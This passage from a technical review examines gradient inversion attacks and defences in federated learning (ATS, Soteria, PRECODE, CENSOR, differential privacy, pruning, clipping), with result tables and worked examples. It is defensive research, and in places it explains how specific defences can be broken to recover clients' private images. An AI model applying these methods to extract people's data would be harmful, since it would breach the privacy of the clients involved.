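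Against Soteria, they discarded the altered layer's gradient and matched all the others. An attacker doesn't know which layer the client has altered, but can try each in turn. This attack also worked almost perfectly early in training and less well later. The Soteria test covers ten passes through the data, about 15,600 steps, which is far longer than the ATS test. To save time, they trained the network without Soteria and applied the defence only to the gradients they attacked.

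They conclude that ATS protects images only after some training, because a random network's gradients are easy to invert whatever the input. But the plots cover only ATS and Soteria, with no undefended network for comparison, so the decline in reconstruction quality may come entirely from training rather than from ATS.

The attack on PRECODE does not become less successful as training proceeds. Balunović and colleagues attacked a network made only of fully connected layers and recovered every image perfectly, with PSNR values above 150. They divided the first layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients. PRECODE's random numbers change each neuron's error signal, but the error signal cancels in the division. This should work at any stage of training, as long as some error signal in the first layer isn't zero. It is therefore a mistake to group PRECODE with the other two defences as evidence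 that early training is the most dangerous stage.

In *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, PRECODE's designers, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), replied that removing the biases blocks the division without reducing accuracy. They also found another way to break their own defence. An ordinary search fails against PRECODE because the module draws new random numbers at each attack iteration, so the guess's gradient changes even when the guess does not. The search works again if the attacker ignores the gradients of the module and every layer after it. On a fully connected network, this raised the SSIM from 0.01 to 1.00, but took 3.3 times as many attack iterations on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 times as many on handwritten digits. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, PRECODE still gave considerable protection against this attack, with an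 SSIM of 0.16 compared with 0.56 for the undefended network.

### After 500 steps, with tuned attacks

Balunović and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison of four attacks, at step 0 and step 500 of training. The simulated clients added random noise to their gradients, in some cases after setting half of the entries to zero ("pruning"). One of the four was the group's own Bayesian attack, which uses the exact distribution of the client's noise. The group tried about 500 combinations of settings for each attack and kept the best. The table gives the average PSNR over 100 CIFAR-10 images.

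| Change to the gradient | Best attack, step 0 | Best attack, step 500 | Squared distance, step 0 | Squared distance, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.86 | 18.64 | 21.81 | 18.64 |
| Laplacian noise | 21.89 | 19.11 | 21.02 | 18.37 |
| Pruning and Gaussian noise | 20.73 | 18.67 | 16.60 | 15.61 |
| Pruning and Laplacian noise | 20.54 | 18.51 | 16.25 | 15.32 |

After 500 steps, the best attack had lost 2.0 to 3.2 dB on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 to 3.8 dB on handwritten digits, so its errors were 1.5 to 2.4 times as large. Every row shows a decline, but it is much gentler than the collapse against ATS within 50 steps.

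With pruned gradients, the choice of attack affects the score more than 500 training steps do. Against pruning and Gaussian noise, the Bayesian attack scores 18.67 at step 500, while the squared-distance attack scores 16.60 at step 0. A defender who tested a trained network against the weaker attack would overestimate how much protection training provides.

Part of the decline may also come from the noise, which had the same strength at both steps and so hides more of the gradient when the gradient is smaller. The test therefore can't show how much protection an undefended client would gain from 500 steps of training.

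### The first five rounds

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the papers introducing GGL, GIAS and GIFD, the three attacks that search with a generator, had tested them only on models with random weights. They ran these three attacks, GradInversion and the cosine attack over the first five rounds of simulated federated training. To simulate more than a thousand clients with less compute, they used one victim with a single image and one other client with a batch of 1,024.

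In about the first two rounds, some attacks recovered the victim's image, while others recovered only details such as eyes or texture. After that, only GGL produced sharp pictures, but, like its bird images, they didn't show the client's photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their defence for the first few passes over the data.

Their evidence is a grid of pictures, with one row per attack and one column per round, and no scores or success rates. The pictures get worse, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed in round 4 or whether different settings would have made it work. The unit of time is also unclear, because they call the columns both "epochs" (full passes over the data) and "rounds". If a round is one step on 1,025 images, the first two rounds cover about 2,000 images, whereas two full passes over a dataset of 50,000 images would take almost 100 such steps.

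If the dangerous period is only the first two rounds, the risk to a participant depends on the size of the federation. With 1,000 phones in each round from a population of a million, only one phone in 500 would take part in either round, so most phone users would be protected. A hospital in a federation of ten would probably take part in both, and its images would be exposed even if every later round were safe.

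### Rounds and local steps

Wei and colleagues state the claim about later rounds most directly, but the accompanying images vary the number of local steps, from one to nine, rather than the round. In their simulations, clients take 100 local steps per round, for 100 rounds on most datasets.

An experiment could test whether the stage of training affects the attack by comparing rounds. Suppose a client holds one image and takes one local step in round 1 and another in round 100. Both times, the server receives a single gradient and knows the exact weights used to compute it. If the attack works in round 1 and fails in round 100, the cause must be the change in the weights.

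Local steps protect a client less when the attack accounts for them. Geiping and colleagues let a client take 100 local steps on one image, starting from an untrained network, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Their attack replays the local steps on each guess and compares the combined update with the client's, and the reconstruction was as good as after a few steps. It failed only with a learning rate of 0.1, which they say would have made the training diverge. The CPL attack of Wei and colleagues doesn't replay the steps, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 29 per cent after ten steps. That decline is therefore at least partly a limitation of the attack.

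They also conclude from the same pictures that clients leak less if they share updates only after several local steps. The pictures do support this, at least against an attack that doesn't replay the steps. The claim about later rounds may still be right, since Du and colleagues also found less leakage when they attacked models at later stages of training, but it needs support from experiments that vary the round.

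### Starting from a pre-trained network

Many projects download a network already trained on public images and adapt it to their own task, instead of training from random weights. If the first rounds are dangerous because the weights are random, clients in these projects should be safer from the start.

Hoang and colleagues tested this setting with 224 × 224 pixel chest X-rays and a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. They ran a version of the cosine attack after training the network on 1, 20 or 150 images. They searched for the best attack settings in each case, so poor tuning is less likely to explain their results than in most of these tests. The X-ray was still recognisable after training on 20 and on 150 images, although the scores were somewhat worse than after training on one. They report in one place that more training reduced the quality of the reconstructions and in another that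 it had little effect.

A network already trained on over a million ImageNet photographs changes little after 150 more images, so the result is weak evidence about how leakage changes during training. It is better evidence that a pre-trained network can leak a recognisable X-ray before it has learned much about X-rays.

*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) describes a test on chest X-rays in which researchers attacked clients in the first round and again after four rounds of training. The later attack was significantly more successful, with a mean PSNR of 18.42 on a ResNet-50 and 11.7 on a DenseNet-121. Gradients were larger in the first round, so larger gradients didn't go with better reconstructions in this test.

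This is the clearest evidence against the idea that the first round is always the worst. But four rounds is very early in a run of hundreds, and the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.25 on the ResNet-50. A PSNR of 11.7 is also poor, so the improvement on the DenseNet may not matter much to a patient. The DenseNet, at least, was pre-trained, so a few rounds may have adapted its ImageNet features to X-rays and made them more informative, but the experiment doesn't test this.

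Batch normalisation can also distort comparisons between stages. In training mode, a network normalises its values with the averages and variances of the current batch. In inference mode, it uses stored values collected during training. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that YOLOv8-nano, a small network that finds objects in photographs, resisted attack in training mode, even with one image per batch, but was vulnerable in inference mode. Clients normally train it in training mode, so the vulnerable case isn't the realistic one. A comparison of stages must use the same mode throughout. Even then, in inference mode the stored values start at defaults and change during training, so any difference between early and late attacks would partly reflect the normalisation.

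### Two results about other questions

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive peeling attack recovered ImageNet batches almost completely from networks with random initial weights. Their abstract calls the target an "honestly trained network", but "honestly" means that the server didn't tamper with the weights. The result is strong evidence that the attack works in the first round, but it doesn't show whether the attack works in later rounds.

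Another kind of attack does get stronger with training. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) includes an older model inversion attack, which builds a typical picture of each class rather than recovering the image behind a particular update. On a dataset of faces, where each class is one person, the pictures looked more like the training photographs after more passes over the data, because the attack depends on the model having learned what each person looks like. A client who waits until late in training to join may therefore reduce the risk from gradient leakage while the risk from model inversion grows.

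### A test that would separate exposure from tuning

In most of these experiments, two things change at once. The gradient may reveal less as the network learns, and the attack's settings, which usually suit untrained networks, may fit it less well. Balunović and colleagues found that attacks are very sensitive to their settings, and they describe their tuning as one search per attack, not one per stage. A better experiment would work as follows:

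1. Train a network from random weights and save it after 0, 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps, then after 1, 5 and 20 passes over the data. Do the same with a pre-trained network. The early saves need to be close together because the collapse against ATS happened within 50 steps.
2. Choose 100 images and use the same ones at every save, half from the training data and half that the network never sees. Compute each image's gradient in a single local step, without noise and always in the same normalisation mode.
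3. Tune the attack again at every save, on other images, with the same number of trials each time.
4. Report the attack success rate, the number of attack iterations and the reconstruction error. Count failed searches in the iterations and include every image in the error.

All three measures are needed because one can rise while another falls. Judging success by similarity to the original image also avoids counting a useless reconstruction as a match just because the gradients have become small.

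Tuning would take most of the compute. Trying 480 settings on five images at each of eight checkpoints takes 19,200 attacks. Huang and colleagues estimate 0.25 GPU hours per attack on a ResNet-18, so tuning would take 4,800 GPU hours for one training run, while the final attacks on 100 images per checkpoint would add only 200. A smaller grid or network would need much less, but the compute required probably explains why researchers usually tune once, on an untrained network.

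Tuning still can't prove that no better attack exists. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a useful check that starts the search from a partly corrupted copy of the private image, which no real attacker would have. If the search on a trained network repairs this copy but fails when it starts from noise, the gradient still contains enough information to identify the image, and a better search might find it. If the search moves away from the original even when it starts nearby, the gradient match no longer leads to the right image, and better settings for the same search are unlikely to help. Running this check at every saved checkpoint would show whether a falling score means that clients are safer or only that the attack has trouble finding the image.

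## Tests on gradients altered by noise, clipping or pruning

Clients can make an attack harder by adding random noise to their gradients before sending them, shortening gradients that are too long (clipping), or setting the smallest entries to zero (pruning). The shared model then learns from less accurate gradients, so a useful test measures the drop in the model's accuracy as well as in the quality of the reconstructed images.

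### Noise

Zhu and colleagues added random noise to every gradient entry, ran their attack on the noisy gradients, and measured the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the same noise. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020 with their CPL attack. The table gives the results for Gaussian noise.

| Noise scale | Zhu and colleagues: accuracy | Zhu and colleagues: image recognisable? | Wei and colleagues: accuracy | Wei and colleagues: SSIM |
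|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes | 67.0% | 0.9995 |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes | 66.4% | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes, with flaws | 64.7% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | No | 61.2% | 0.019 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to the gradients stops both attacks. Weaker noise degrades the reconstructed image but doesn't slow the search for it. Wei and colleagues measured an average of 61.8 attack iterations at every noise level up to 0.001.

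They also report a 100 per cent success rate up to that level, but they can't have used their usual rule, which requires a gradient distance below 0.0001. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so noise of 0.001 on each has a squared length of about 0.27. The private image's true gradient differs from the noisy one by exactly this noise, so even the private image itself would miss the threshold by a factor of 2,700. Since they must have judged success some other way, the SSIM is the more useful figure.

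Noise at a scale of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 31 points in Zhu and colleagues' test and by 5.8 points in Wei and colleagues'. The most likely reason for the difference is averaging. Wei and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Independent noise from ten clients partly cancels, so the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical size of $0.01/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.003$. That lies between the levels that lowered accuracy by 3 and 31 points in Zhu and colleagues' test. An attacker who reads one client's update still faces the full 0.01, so a large federation should lose less accuracy for the same protection.

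The two groups may also have meant different amounts of noise. Zhu and colleagues call their figure both a scale and a variance, and if 0.01 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.1. They also trained a more accurate classifier, and a different network may tolerate noise differently. A test that varied only the number of clients would show how much of the difference in results averaging explains.

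Rounding the gradient is a related defence. Zhu and colleagues found that the image could still be recovered from gradients rounded to 16-bit numbers. Rounding to 8-bit integers stopped the attack but cut accuracy to 53.7 per cent.

### Pruning

Pruning costs the model much less. Wei and colleagues removed growing shares of the gradient, smallest entries first:

| Images | Attack still worked at | Attack failed at | Accuracy, full gradient | Accuracy where the attack failed |
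|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80% removed | 90% | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| Faces | 80% | 90% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 50% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Digits | 30% | 40% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

They write that the attack survives 90 per cent pruning on CIFAR-100 and faces, but their figures show a success rate of zero there and an SSIM below 0.02. However, an attack that they count as a failure can still reveal the image. With 40 per cent of the gradient removed, the digits counted as failures despite an average SSIM of 0.89, so many of them were probably legible.

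Accuracy stays high with pruning because clients keep the small entries, add them to later gradients, and send them once the total is large enough. This works for a hospital that takes part in every round, but a phone that takes part once never sends the entries it kept. Pruning may therefore reduce accuracy more in a phone network than these figures suggest.

Zhu and colleagues found that pruning more than 20 per cent of the gradient values made their reconstructions unrecognisable. They recommended pruning as a practical defence because other researchers had compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy. The 20 per cent limit applies to their attack, which started from random noise and had to search for the label, but CPL easily exceeded that limit.

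An attacker can also adapt to pruning by ignoring the zeros. Suppose the true gradient is (0.9, 0.05, −0.4, 0.02) and the client sends (0.9, 0, −0.4, 0). The correct image's gradient doesn't match if the attack treats the zeros as real values, but it matches perfectly if the attack compares only the two entries that the client sent.

By a rough count, pruning 90 per cent of a ResNet-20's gradient leaves about 27,000 entries to determine 3,072 pixel values, so CPL's failure at that level may reflect a weak search more than missing information. Compressing the gradient 300-fold leaves about 900 entries, too few to determine every pixel without an image prior. This suggests that pruning 99 per cent of the gradient is a more defensible target than pruning 20 per cent.

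### Clipping

Clipping a gradient $g$ to a bound $C$ multiplies it by $\min(1, C/\lVert g \rVert)$. With a bound of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, so clipping doesn't weaken an attack on a single image that matches gradients by cosine similarity. Clipping each layer separately changes the proportions between layers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can estimate the bound from the length of each layer's gradient.

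Clipping is more useful in a batch if the client clips each example's gradient before averaging. In the earlier batch of 32 cat photos, the hairless cat supplied 74 per cent of the error signal. If clipping cut its gradient to the same length as the others, its share would fall to about 3 per cent. Clipping would also make the model learn more slowly from unusual cats.

### Differential privacy and what it rules out

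Differential privacy combines clipping and noise to limit how much any one training example can affect what an observer sees. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example and any set of outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in E] + \delta .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes each step as follows:

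1. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient to length $C$, which limits the influence of any one example.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and the total depends on the accounting method. For the same noise over 100 rounds on handwritten digits, Wei and colleagues (2023) got totals of 123, 7.5, 1.2 and 0.82 from four methods. All four are upper limits on the same privacy loss, so budgets from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same method.

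The definition leads directly to a limit on reconstruction. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that an attacker would produce a close enough copy of the image if the client had never trained on it. If $E$ is the set of outputs from which the attacker succeeds, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta .$$

Suppose an attacker knows that the client's photo is one of 10,000 equally likely candidates, so $\kappa = 0.0001$. With a budget of 0.82, the chance of picking the right one is at most about 0.02 per cent. With a budget of 8, the limit is about 30 per cent. With a budget of 25, the formula gives a value far above 1, so it sets no useful limit. But if the attacker has no shortlist and $\kappa$ is one in a trillion, a budget of 25 still limits the chance to about 7 per cent. A weak budget can therefore protect a face from reconstruction by an attacker who has never seen it,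 but not from identification by one who already has a shortlist of photos. The limit holds for every attack, including future ones, and at every stage of training.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, give a different kind of bound, on the distance between the private image and its reconstruction. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where $\delta$ is now a probability that the reader chooses, the distance is at least

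$$\frac{C\sigma\left(\sqrt{m} - a_0\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\right)}{l_g},$$

where $m$ is the number of weights, $a_0$ a constant, and $l_g$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. If $C\sigma = 0.01$, $m$ is a million and $l_g = 5$, the distance is at least about 2. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that is a PSNR of about 29, which is still a clear picture.

The bound also assumes that every noisy gradient is the exact gradient of some image, which can't be true when there are more weights than pixels. Suppose an image has one pixel, and each of 10,000 gradient entries equals that pixel plus noise of size 0.1. The bound gives an error of at least about 0.1, but an attacker who averages the entries can recover the pixel to within about 0.001. The bound is therefore not a safe basis for choosing a noise level.

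### A private method that added no noise

In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to tell hot dogs from other food. With a privacy budget of 8, DP-SGD cut the accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-50 from 88.6 to 84.4 per cent. The accuracy of DINOv2, a larger pre-trained network, fell only from 97.2 to 96.4 per cent. They trained only the last layer of both networks, so the noise affected few weights, which probably limited the loss of accuracy.

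They then attacked a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Without protection, the attack recovered a recognisable digit in 200 iterations, but with DP-SGD it produced only noise. The attack often diverged even without a defence, so they chose starting weights on which it worked. They measured accuracy on different networks and images from those they attacked, so the test doesn't show that any one model is both accurate and safe.

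They tested a variant, PDP-SGD, that its designers present as differentially private. It improved accuracy on all three networks, but the attack recovered the digit as well as it did with no protection. PDP-SGD replaces the random noise with a penalty in the loss, which adds $2\kappa' x^2 \theta$ to the gradient entry for a weight $\theta$ with input $x$. With their settings $\kappa'$ is 0.0001, so a weight of 0.5 and an input of 0.8 change the entry by only 0.00006. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues say that the method formally satisfies the definition of differential privacy, but a client that adds no randomness to its gradient can't satisfy it, because two datasets with different gradients then always give different outputs, which no finite privacy budget allows.

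### Noise that shrinks as training goes on

Constant noise limits how good a model can get. For a strongly convex loss, Ren and Zhang bound the lasting drop in quality by a term proportional to $C^2\sigma^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples this term, and more training doesn't remove it. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but constant noise can harm them late in training too.

Wei and colleagues' 2023 defence, Fed-αCDP, reduces the noise during training because they reasoned that early gradients reveal the most. Clients add noise at every local step and scale it to the longest gradient in the current batch, capped at the clipping bound, instead of always scaling it to the bound. In the full version, the noise multiplier $\sigma$ also falls from 15 to 4.85 over training. With the same total privacy budget, accuracy on faces was 68.4 per cent, compared with 64.9 with constant noise and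 69.5 with no noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose less, from 63.3 per cent with constant noise to 64.6. Each local step on CIFAR-10 took four times as long as in ordinary training.

The attack failed against Fed-αCDP in all the leak types tested, even after 300 iterations. But the tests used only gradients from the first local step, when the noise is strongest, so they don't cover the rounds when the defence is weakest.

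The noise shrinks faster than the gradient because the noise multiplier also falls, so relative to the gradient the noise is about three times weaker at the end of training than at the start. If it had shrunk only in proportion to the gradient, as in the earlier 90-fold example, it would hide the image equally well throughout. An attacker who rescales the gradient would therefore find the image easier to reconstruct late in training, unless the trained network hides it in some other way. By the standard formula, a single use of the noise corresponds to a privacy budget of about 0.32 at the start and 1.0 at the end, so a phone that joins only in the last round gets the weakest protection.

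Scaling noise to the batch also undermines the formal guarantee. Differential privacy requires enough noise to mask the biggest change that any possible example could cause, not just the examples in the current batch. Suppose four images have gradients of length 0.1 and an unusual fifth has length 4. With $\sigma = 6$, the noise has a standard deviation of 24 if the fifth image is in the batch and 0.6 if it isn't. Anyone who sees the update can tell from the size of the noise whether the fifth image was included, so the stated budget of 0.82 doesn't hold for this version.

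### CENSOR

Zhang and colleagues designed CENSOR to defend the first few passes over the data. For each layer, the client draws a random vector and removes the part that points along the true gradient, leaving a vector perpendicular to it. The client rescales this vector to the true gradient's length, repeats the process 20 times, and sends the candidate that lowers its loss the most.

The test used ten ImageNet photographs, one at a time, with an untrained ResNet-18. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions, and a lower PSNR is better for the client. The Soteria defence alters one fully connected layer.

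| Defence | Cosine attack | GIAS | GIFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| Clipping | 18.9 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Pruning | 19.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Soteria | 12.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| CENSOR | 12.5 | 12.3 | 13.3 |

Clipping and pruning gave little protection. The cosine attack scored higher on clipped and pruned gradients than on unaltered ones, but the test used only ten images, so the difference could be chance. Adding noise at ten times the scale that nominally stopped Zhu and colleagues' attack lowered GIFD's score by only 3 dB. CENSOR was the only defence that worked against all three attacks.

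The model may not be able to learn from updates perpendicular to the true gradient. A small step in such a direction leaves the loss almost unchanged, and Ren and Zhang prove that it can't lower a convex loss. They also report that a published defence using perpendicular gradients let through part of the true gradient because of an error. After they corrected the error, training sometimes failed.

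CENSOR's published algorithm can also leave a client's gradient unprotected. It starts with the true gradient as the best candidate and replaces it only if a perpendicular one lowers the loss. If none of the 20 does, the client sends the true gradient. This fallback is consistent with a test by Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker recovered meaningful images when clients drew one or five candidates but not when they drew ten or 20. One perpendicular vector should hide the image about as well as the best of 20, so the number of candidates should otherwise matter little. The fallback may also help to explain why CIFAR-10 accuracy reached about 86 per cent after 2,000 rounds both with and without CENSOR.

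They also tested an attacker who knows how CENSOR works, generates many perpendicular gradients and averages them. GIFD's PSNR barely moved, from 13.32 to 13.39. But averaging random vectors recovers little, and an attacker with a shortlist of photos could simply compute each candidate's gradient and check whether it is perpendicular to the update in every layer. In a layer with a million weights, a wrong photo would typically give a cosine of about 0.001, while the right one gives zero apart from rounding. The right photo's gradient would also have the same length as the update in each layer. CENSOR therefore appears to fail against an attacker with a shortlist, though it hides too much for anyone to rebuild an unknown photo.

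### If later rounds leak too

After the first training passes, a CENSOR client sends its true gradients. This is safe only if attacks late in training are as weak as the ones Zhang and colleagues tried. The division attack on fully connected layers works at any stage of training, and attack success did not decline as training went on for the cosine attack on a small network or in the chest X-ray test.

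A schedule based on the round number also relies on the server to report that number honestly. An active server could send a client freshly randomised weights labelled round 500, and the client would apply its weakest protection to the kind of gradient that the schedule is meant to protect most. Noise scaled to the gradient's length would partly correct for this, because untrained networks usually produce long gradients. A client could also measure its own loss on the model it receives and use full protection whenever the loss is high. That would catch the randomised weights, and probably also a server that swaps rows in the last layer to make a trained network's gradients large again.

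## Realistic simulations and deployed systems

Researchers often give attackers in experiments information that a real server may lack, such as the correct labels, the statistics of the private batch, or the exact gradient of a few images. Several groups have tested attacks without this information, and they disagree about how much danger remains.

### Withholding batch statistics and labels

Huang and colleagues found that the released code for Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack gave the attacker the batch-normalisation statistics of the private batch. Suppose a value is 6 in a batch with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Batch normalisation passes (6 − 4)/2 = 1 to the next layer. An attacker who assumes a mean of 3 gets 1.5, so even the true image does not reproduce the client's gradient.

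Huang and colleagues then tested clients that keep these statistics private and release only their averages over all the training data when training ends. When the attacker used these averages in place of the batch's own statistics, reconstructions of 16 CIFAR-10 images were poor. They improved a lot when the attacker normalised each guessed batch with its own statistics and only penalised guesses that strayed far from the released averages, though some detail was missing. On a single ImageNet photograph, even this method produced nothing recognisable.

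The result applies only to networks that use batch normalisation. Vision transformers normalise each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to hide. Du and colleagues argue that an attacker can't rely on the statistics, partly because designers can easily replace batch-normalisation layers. But replacing them also removes the obstacle that protected the ImageNet photograph.

In a separate test on 16 CIFAR-10 images, Huang and colleagues hid the labels and made the attacker search for them along with the images. Quality dropped, but they call this the worst case for an attacker. An attacker can often count the labels first, even when several images share one. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) introduced an estimate of this kind:

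$$n_k \approx B\left(\bar p_k - \frac{\Delta w_k}{\bar a}\right).$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images of class $k$ in a batch of size $B$, and $\bar p_k$ is the average probability that the network gives to that class. $\Delta w_k$ is the sum of the last layer's weight gradient for the class, and $\bar a$ is the typical sum of that layer's inputs, so the fraction approximates the average error signal. In the earlier batch of two cat photos and a dog photo, the average error signals were about −0.47 for cat, 0.17 for dog and 0.30 for bird, and the network gave every photo probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for those classes. The formula gives 3 × (0.2 + 0.47) ≈ 2 cats, 3 × (0.5 − 0.17) ≈ 1 dog and no birds, whereas the signs alone did not reveal the dog.

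The attacker doesn't know the average probabilities, so they estimate them by running random images through the network. This works best on an untrained network, which gives similar outputs for all images. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes one counting method that gets much worse as the network's accuracy improves, and a newer one that also works on well-trained networks.

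### Clients that send their statistics

In some systems, clients return their stored batch-normalisation statistics along with the weights. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) studied this case for medical images in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* At each local step, the network updates its stored mean to 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean. If the server sends out a stored mean of 5.0 and gets back 4.9 after one step, the batch's mean was (4.9 − 4.5)/0.1 = 4.0. A client that takes one local step and returns its stored statistics therefore reveals the batch statistics that Huang and colleagues' clients kept private. After several steps, the batches' statistics blend and the attacker can only estimate them.

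Hatamizadeh and colleagues simulated nine clients training a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays over 100 rounds. Eight clients each held between 8 and 512 images, used batches of four or eight, and went through their data once per round. The ninth had a single image. The attack replayed the updates to the stored statistics and started its search from the average of a public collection of chest X-rays.

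That starting picture had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.37 to the ninth client's image, so they measured leakage as the relative improvement over that baseline. A reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.74 would score 1, and one with 0.30 would score −0.19. Only the ninth client scored above zero. One of the others had eight images in a single batch, so it took one local step per round. Averaging gradients over eight X-rays was enough to defeat this attack without the protection of extra local steps.

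The ninth client's image became easier to recover as training went on, although the first rounds are expected to leak most. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that the network had learned better features for the task, and they got less recognisable images from a network trained from scratch. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that pre-trained weights make a network less responsive to clients' data and so harder to attack. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' evidence is direct but narrow, since it comes from a client with one image. For clients with more data, reconstructions from late in training started to look like real X-rays but matched none of the training images.

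### Undoing many local steps

An attacker can replay the client's training on guessed images to undo many local steps. This requires the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, which a server that distributes the training program usually knows. The server doesn't know which image went into which batch. Sixteen images can fill four successive batches of four in about 63 million ways, and clients usually reshuffle the images before every pass.

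*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) describes an attack on clients that take many local training steps before sharing an update. The attack simulates the client's training on guessed images and favours guesses in which each pass contains the same images, in any order. When clients trained on 50 small, simple images of handwritten characters for 100 local steps (ten passes over ten batches of five), it recovered more than 45 per cent of the images, compared with under 10 per cent for a baseline attack.

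Guo and colleagues measured how much the server's knowledge of the clients' training settings helps the attack. They ran the cosine attack on FedAvg updates from CIFAR-100 clients. The attacker replayed the training using the correct settings, replayed it using wrong ones, or treated the whole update as one gradient. The table gives the PSNR for each case.

| Passes | Batch size | Correct settings | Wrong settings | No replay |
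|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.13 | 11.08 | 11.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.99 | 12.36 | 11.44 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.17 | 13.67 | 11.62 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.51 | 10.93 | 11.48 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.58 | 11.63 | 10.48 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.85 | 12.22 | 11.03 |

Correct settings add up to 4 dB, but even the best score is poor. Contrary to the usual pattern, the informed attack improved with larger batches, probably because a client with a fixed number of images takes fewer steps when its batches are larger. Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg itself resists search attacks, but in this setting they tested only the cosine attack, which cannot make use of the same images returning in every pass.

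Du and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the attacking server knew the client's batch size. They attacked clients that made one pass over their data in batches of four CIFAR-10 images. After ten batches, the LPIPS distance was 0.143 when the server knew the batch size and 0.145 when it treated the update as one gradient. Each step used four new images, so by then the server had to recover 40 at once, and the test can't separate the effect of more steps from that of more images.

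Du and colleagues also treat an LPIPS above 0.1 as a failed reconstruction, a rule so strict that Huang and colleagues' average single-image reconstruction would fail it. LPIPS scores from different studies aren't perfectly comparable, so the point at which local steps make an image unrecognisable is less certain than Du and colleagues' tables suggest. In a stricter test, the client repeated its steps on the same four images, and LPIPS rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.252 after eight, a loss of quality too large to attribute to the cut-off.

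### Why the verdicts differ

Four recent studies tested existing attacks under conditions their authors consider closer to practice: those by Zhu, Huang and Xie, by Guo and colleagues, by Du and colleagues, and by Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024), whose benchmark, *FEDLAD*, repeats attacks throughout training. Fan and colleagues instead designed a new passive attack, FedLeak, and report that it succeeds.

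| Study | What the attacker receives | Images and network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Huang and Xie | FedAvg updates after 1 to 5 passes, batches of 10 or 50 | Mostly CIFAR, small convolutional network | No existing attack effectively breaches client data |
| Baglin and colleagues | One gradient from a batch of 8, every 500 training steps | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, LeNet (a small early network) | GradInversion does best under specific conditions; defences cost accuracy |
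| Guo and colleagues | Mostly one gradient, batches of 1 to 64 | CIFAR, faces and ImageNet, mostly ResNet-18 | Search is the most practical attack but weak; generators depend on too much; analytic attacks are easy to detect |
| Du and colleagues | One gradient, batches of 1 to 100; separately, up to 10 local steps | 32 × 32 to 512 × 512 pixels, ResNet-18 | Attacks are constrained, fragile and easy to defend against |
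| Fan and colleagues | Updates that clients may have altered, without batch statistics or similar images | Settings common in research and industry | High-fidelity reconstruction is still possible |

The amount of data each client holds explains part of the disagreement. In Zhu, Huang and Xie's experiments with 100 clients, each client held about 500 CIFAR images, so one pass in batches of ten took 40 to 50 local steps. The cosine attack produced vaguely recognisable pictures. With ten clients and ten times as much data each, it produced only coloured blocks. With 1,000 clients holding about 50 images each, an attack written for FedAvg recovered high-quality images from a network with one hidden layer. This result is an exception to their conclusion, and it fits the 45 per cent recovery rate for handwritten characters. Phone users often hold little data, so this result may apply to them better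 than the main experiments do.

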